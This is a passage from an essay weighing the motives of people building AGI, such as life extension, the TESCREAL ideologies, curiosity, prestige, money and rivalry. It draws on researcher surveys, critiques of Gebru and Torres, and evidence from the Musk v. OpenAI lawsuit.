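Most respondents in both of the larger samples were academics. In the London survey, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23 per cent included government employees and people in industry. Some respondents were social scientists who study AI, or scientists from other fields who use it as a tool. The published results do not give separate figures for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or any other leading laboratory.

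Those people probably differ from the average author of an AI paper. In spring 2025, Fortune (2025) described a clear split between company leaders, who were predicting AGI within a few years, and academics. Over three-quarters of the association's respondents thought scaling existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. People who believed the leaders' forecasts had more reason to join the companies. Models have improved a great deal since these surveys, so some academics may have changed their minds.

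The London survey hints at the views of people in companies generally, who were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 per cent, against 4 per cent elsewhere), which would be surprising if most of them were true believers. Many of them presumably worked for ordinary firms that use AI.

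Even a perfect survey of the whole field would reveal little about a small group within it. Suppose that 3,000 of the 165,226 authors on the London list worked at the leading laboratories, and that all of them wanted to live for ever but nobody else did. The survey would show that fewer than 2 per cent of AI researchers had this aim. A reporter could call it a fringe view, even though everyone building the most advanced systems held it. Conversely, a hope that many academics share in a mild form could be rare among the people with the most influence.

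### Questions that would measure it

A survey of these aims would need two samples, one of published AI researchers and another of current technical staff at the leading laboratories. Whoever ran it should report the two separately. An outside body would have to hold the answers so that employers could not see them. It could ask:

1. *Why do you do your present work?* This should come first and leave room for a free answer, as in Cook's survey, so that nobody mentions immortality merely because the questionnaire did.

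2. *Divide 100 points among these reasons for doing it.* The list would include curiosity, pay, career prospects, colleagues, making AI safer, curing disease, ending ageing, reducing suffering and creating minds greater than human ones. People can tick every worthy reason on an ordinary list, but here they have to take points from one to give to another.

3. *Would you like AI to end ageing, and how likely is it to do so in your lifetime?* These need separate answers, because many people may want it and think it impossible, while others may expect it and feel uneasy. The same pair of questions would work for disease, suffering and minds greater than human ones.

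4. *Did you first take this hope seriously before or after you chose to work on AI?* A hope that came later can't explain the choice, though it may explain why the person stayed.

5. *Suppose you learned that AI would never lengthen anyone's life. Would you keep your job, change what you work on or leave the field?* People are poor at predicting what they would do, but someone who answers "nothing would change" has given good evidence that longer lives are not their main reason.

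6. *Would it be acceptable for AI to take humanity's place as the leading form of intelligence if people went on living well? What if they died out?* A single question about "replacement" would mix two very different opinions.

Some people may hide a hope that they find embarrassing, even in an anonymous survey. Researchers who study sensitive opinions address this with a list experiment. They divide respondents into two groups at random and show one group four ordinary statements, such as "I enjoy solving hard problems". The other group sees the same four plus "I hope AI will let me avoid dying". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, so nobody has to admit to any particular one. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, researchers would estimate that about 30 per cent of the second group hold the hope.

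The method needs a large sample. If answers within each group typically differ from the average by about one statement, even a sample as large as the London survey's would leave a margin of error of about six percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a hope that a third of researchers hold but keep quiet about, but not to tell whether 2 per cent or 7 per cent hold it.

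## Are the stated aims the real reasons?

Until someone runs a survey like that, the only way to judge what motivates the people building AGI is to look at what they write, whom they know and what they do. The best-known attempt is a 2024 paper in *First Monday* by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who accuses Silicon Valley of pro-extinctionism. Gebru and Torres concluded that a family of utopian ideas descended from eugenics drives the pursuit of AGI.

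### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres call this family TESCREAL, after the initials of seven movements. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation between them, Torres says they invented the acronym because their paper had become unmanageable. Whenever they mentioned Bostrom, for example, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, had helped to found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with effective altruists. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic guide to their paper, describes the movements roughly as follows.

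| Movement | Main idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond human limits | Huxley's essay of 1957; a movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespans can grow without limit, with the help of free markets | 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon cause a break in human history | The word dates from 1991 |
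| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer it | Goertzel's manifesto of 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | The website LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | An Oxford centre, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter more than almost anything else | Late 2010s |

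According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres read what leading figures in AGI had written, used journalists' investigations to trace money between organisations, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock through breeding. Its supporters encouraged people they considered fit to have more children and tried to stop others from having any. California ran a programme of forced sterilisation from 1909 to 1979. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Gebru and Torres regard modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, in which new technology would let people change themselves within a single generation. They say the old prejudices survive, citing a preoccupation with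 IQ and approving references to Charles Murray, whom they consider a racist. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition".

Huxley's role is well documented, and prejudice among people who want to redesign humanity would be a good reason not to let them. But people can take up an idea without knowing its history or sharing its founders' aims. Doctors wanted to cure disease long before Galton, and an engineer can hope AI will cure cancer without having got that hope from him. Gebru's most direct link is Goertzel, who wrote about "transhuman AGI". That is good evidence about Goertzel himself, but Gebru also says he had not been very influential in her part of the field, and he runs none of the companies now closest to AGI.

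The financial ties are more recent. Besides the early investments in DeepMind, Globaia lists more than $1.6 million from Thiel to Yudkowsky's institute. Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, later gave it $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist and cryptocurrency trader later convicted of fraud.

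Gebru and Torres conclude that TESCREAL ideas drive the race to AGI. They accept that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views, and their claim is about the people who set the goals and fund the work. Globaia adds that many researchers don't know the movements exist. Torres makes the claim more strongly in *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, which says the race emerged "to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia".

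### Shared premises, opposite conclusions

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI development and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to shape the future, and that humanity's descendants could spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and the right to criticise rulers.

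Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Brennan also notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements.

In the conversation with Gebru, Torres says that the two camps want much the same future and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That seems right about Yudkowsky and many accelerationists, but it is a problem for the thesis, because if one person with these hopes can found an AI company and another can campaign to close it, the hopes alone can't explain why the company exists. Much of the rest of Brennan's essay attacks Torres's opposition to economic growth, which is irrelevant to why other people build AI.

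Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, share some of Gebru's concerns about how people define intelligence but warn that AGI's critics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, while Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. People who want such different machines may well want them for different reasons.

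### What shared founders and funders can prove

These ties show that people knew one another, had heard the same ideas and could help one another. The help mattered a great deal to DeepMind because ordinary investors would not back it. Without transhumanists and their friends, the first AGI companies would probably have appeared some years later.

We can't infer what a recipient wants from who funds it, however. Thiel was also the first outside investor in Facebook, and nobody takes that as evidence that Facebook aimed to end death. Sometimes the donor's purpose is unclear too. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Karnofsky, who ran the foundation at the time and wanted a say in how OpenAI handled risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that the same foundation has put $336 million into research on making AI safe. The donors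 meant this research to prevent a disaster, though critics can argue that it helps the companies.

Some of the links are very weak. Globaia lists a grant to the Center for AI Safety as money for xAI because the centre's director, Hendrycks, advises that company. Hendrycks is also a critic of utilitarians at AI companies.

The movements' share of the money has also shrunk. OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, but the company later said it had received only about $135 million in donations. Microsoft's investment had grown to a reported $10 billion by 2023, and Microsoft had a commercial motive, since it sells software. Even Bankman-Fried's $500 million was an investment rather than a donation, and the administrators of his bankrupt companies later sold the stake for about $1.3 billion.

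Gebru and Torres started with prominent people in AGI and looked for ties to the movements. To show that the ideas drove the race, they would also have to ask how many people with the same ties never tried to build AGI, and how many tried without having those ties. DeepSeek, whose founder talks about curiosity, seems to be trying to build AGI without them.

So did the scientists who made neural networks work. Gebru says that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, were not part of the bundle, and that their field later merged with companies like DeepMind and OpenAI. Torres remembers how hard it was to get such people to take superintelligence seriously. In the reference entry, Torres writes that utopian ideologies "inspired, launched, sustained, and accelerated" the race. They did help to launch it, but the case that they sustain it is much weaker, because companies would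 now carry on without them for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Curiosity

At a Royal Society conference in London in 2015, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that Bostrom then asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The article compares this to Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only once it works.

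Hinton had just admitted that his field might do great harm, and he could have defended it by mentioning cures, as Sun's researchers often did in much the same position. Mills would call such ready-made justifications a vocabulary of motive. Hinton declined to use them, which makes his answer unusually believable. His answer also fits his career, since he took up neural networks in the 1970s and kept working on them through long periods when he could expect neither money nor fame from them.

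He does not expect AI to save him from death, either. Programs, unlike brains, can have backup copies, and MIT Sloan quotes him as saying of digital minds, "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us."

Curiosity is a better explanation for studying intelligence than for racing to build it. Someone who only wants to know how intelligence works can learn a lot from a small model, and has no reason to mind if a rival finds the answer and publishes it.

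### Prestige

A scientist who wants credit for the discovery cares very much who makes it. Few people admit to this motive, but employers have to take account of it. In 2016 Apple began to let its AI researchers publish their work, after its secrecy had made it hard to recruit them.

Status also came up in OpenAI's private correspondence. In a September 2017 email to Altman and Musk, which Musk's later lawsuit made public, Sutskever wrote on behalf of himself and Brockman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to Altman. He asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They had worked with Altman for nearly two years and could not tell, which is a reason for outsiders to be cautious about their own guesses.

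### Money

Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying the charity he had helped to fund, and Brockman's private notes became important evidence. Fortune (2026) quotes an entry from September 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman also worried that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" their "ability to choose" and "the economics". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion by the trial in May 2026. Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's charitable foundation. Brockman testified that his financial interests still came second to the mission, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

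Brockman's notes show that he wanted to be very rich, but not that this was all he wanted. Musk's lawyers picked the lines that helped their case and had no reason to include any about disease. Even the famous entry is about more than money. Sherwood News reports that Brockman described the moment as "a fork in the road", at which OpenAI could give Musk total control or raise capital as a business. Just before the line about a billion dollars, he asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose.

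Some definitions of AGI also refer to money. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* points out that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Lawyers need measurable conditions, and profit is easier to measure than benefit to humanity, so these definitions are only weak evidence of what anyone hopes for.

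The prospect of wealth can explain much of the hiring since about 2012, but not why Moravec, Hinton or Legg took up the subject, because there was little money in it when they did.

### Fear that a rival will get there first

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. This email, which also came out in the lawsuit, is the plainest record of why OpenAI began, and Altman doesn't mention cures or longer lives in it.

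Gebru similarly thinks that whenever Musk can't control a company that is trying to build AGI, he warns of an apocalypse and then starts or backs another company. He did so after Google bought DeepMind, and again in 2023, when he signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development and then announced xAI, which he had registered about two weeks before the letter appeared. Altman's testimony at the trial also suggests that Musk wanted control. According to DW, Altman said Musk never opposed turning OpenAI into a business, but at first demanded 90 per cent of it and always insisted on a majority. As the defendant, Altman had an obvious interest in saying so.

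If Gebru is right about Musk, his wish for control explains more of his conduct than any belief about posthumans does, which is awkward for the TESCREAL thesis.

Someone who only wanted people cured would not care which company cured them. AI leaders reply that it matters who builds general intelligence first, because a careless or malicious winner could do terrible harm. They may be sincere, but the leaders of several companies say this about each other, and someone who just wanted to win would say it too.

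### Grief and fear of death

Bereavement often came too late to explain why these researchers took up AI or wanted to end death. Kurzweil was already working on AI before his father died, and Yudkowsky already wanted to abolish death before he lost his brother. Hinton lost two wives to cancer and often talks about what AI could do for medicine, but he had been working on neural networks for about two decades before the first died. Amodei's move from physics to biology and then to AI fits the bereavement explanation best. Grief is also so common that a biographer could find some in almost any life.

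Fear of death is even more common, so it can't explain by itself why a few people build AI. They would also need to believe that AI is their best chance of survival. Bostrom seems to have both the fear and the belief. In 2015 he complained to the *New Yorker* about the first signs of ageing, and summed up the attitude of the transhumanists he came from as "where are my life-extension pills". Yet he became famous for urging caution, and he has never run an AI company.

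### Paying for the hope

Several motives can lead to the same behaviour, so the most useful cases for telling them apart are those where each would make people act differently. For instance, someone who only pretends to hope for a longer life is unlikely to spend much on it.

The *New Yorker*'s reporter noticed that Bostrom wore a leather band round his ankle with contact details for the cryonics company Alcor. Bostrom pays fees to have his body frozen within hours of his death, and two colleagues at his institute signed up when he did. Kurzweil is also a member. Alcor charges roughly $200,000 to preserve a whole body, but most members pay through life insurance, so joining costs less than it sounds. It also invites ridicule, however. Altman made a much weaker commitment when he paid Nectome a refundable $10,000 deposit. The $180 million he put into Retro Biosciences is far more convincing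 evidence that he wants to extend life.

All these people evidently want to live longer, but that may not be why they work on AI. Altman, for example, could have backed Retro if OpenAI had never existed. To test the link, one has to look at what people gave up to work on AI. Sutskever told the *New York Times* in 2018 that he had turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI paid him. He was already well paid, having received more than $1.9 million from OpenAI in 2016, but he clearly wanted something else more than the highest salary. It may have been the mission, the freedom to choose his research or a place in history.

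Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. This suggests he wasn't there for the money, but he could still have wanted power or fame.

### Words from before the money

Hopes that a person described before AI was profitable are better evidence of their motives, because the person had no product to advertise. This evidence is strong for Yudkowsky, whose essays from 1996 to 2001 are almost entirely about such hopes. It is also good for Hassabis, whose interest in protein folding and plan for DeepMind both came before AI was profitable. Google had already bought DeepMind when he listed disease, climate change and poverty as problems for AI at the Royal Society in 2015, so that list is weaker evidence.

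The evidence for the stated aim is weaker in Altman's case. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he wrote the email about Google. He began to stress cures only ten years later, when he was raising money for data centres. He may well have come to believe in them as the models improved, but a hope he took up later could not have been his reason for founding the company.

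### Private words

If people say one thing in public and another in private, the public version is probably for show. On 6 November 2017 Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Afterwards, Fortune reports, Brockman wrote in his journal that if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a business that also commits itself to a social purpose.) OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019. According to Tom's Hardware, the company has acknowledged that the journal is real but has disputed parts of others' interpretation of it.

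The trial did not settle whether anybody had lied. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late; it did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge adopted the verdict and that OpenAI says it never promised to stay a nonprofit.

At worst, the entry shows that Brockman foresaw misleading a donor about the company's legal form. He could have done that and still believed that AGI would help humanity, and that belief might have made misleading the donor easier to excuse. The best-known passages from the lawsuit are about control, money and Google. In them, the founders don't privately scorn the idea of curing disease or express a longing to escape death, but this is not very informative because they were arguing about who would run the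 company.

Amodei's leaked words were closer to his public ones. In July 2025 *Wired* published a message in which he told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He was unhappy about this, but wrote that never letting a bad person benefit was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He also argues in public that Anthropic has to stay at the front of the field to do any good. The message shows how much such an aim can be used to justify, but it does not suggest that he has a different aim in private.

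### When the aim and the profit diverge

OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they would not need to make a financial return. In 2019 the company began allowing investors a return, capped at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap would go to its charity. It abolished the cap in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the business and promised to spend $25 billion, partly on health and curing diseases, which would make it one of the largest donors to medicine ever.

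OpenAI's leaders say they could not have paid for the computers with donations alone. That is believable, since donors had given only about $135 million. But the leaders changed the founders' original commitment each time it got in the way of raising money.

OpenAI's 2018 charter also promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. That promise could show whether OpenAI cares more about its mission or about winning. Hassabis and Amodei both think AGI is near, and OpenAI is still competing with both of their companies. It can say that neither is close enough or that neither shares its values, and the charter leaves that judgment to OpenAI.

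Hassabis has a mixed record. According to the *New Yorker*, DeepMind's sale to Google came with a ban on using DeepMind's work for espionage or defence, as well as the ethics board. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google, after years of talks, had rejected DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the post that explained the new policy. He compromised on military work and stayed at Google. He has never compromised on medicine, but Google has never asked him to give up a profitable business for it.

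### Mixed motives

A sincere aim can also make a person rich. An executive who believes that AI will cure cancer has good reason to raise money, hire quickly and build data centres, and the same steps increase the value of the executive's shares. As long as the work serves both the cure and the executive's wealth, nobody can find out which one the executive would give up, and the executive may not know either. The prospect of wealth may also tempt the executive to accept the belief without examining it closely. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If they do, that will be strong evidence that money was not their main motive, although a fifth of several billion dollars would still leave a person extremely rich.

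Different motives can also explain different decisions by the same person. Hinton took up neural networks because he wanted to know how the brain learns. In 2012 he and two students put their tiny company up for auction, and he has said he needed the money to provide for a son with learning difficulties. Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that when the bidding reached $44 million, Hinton stopped the auction and sold to Google, because he cared more about where they would work than a higher price.
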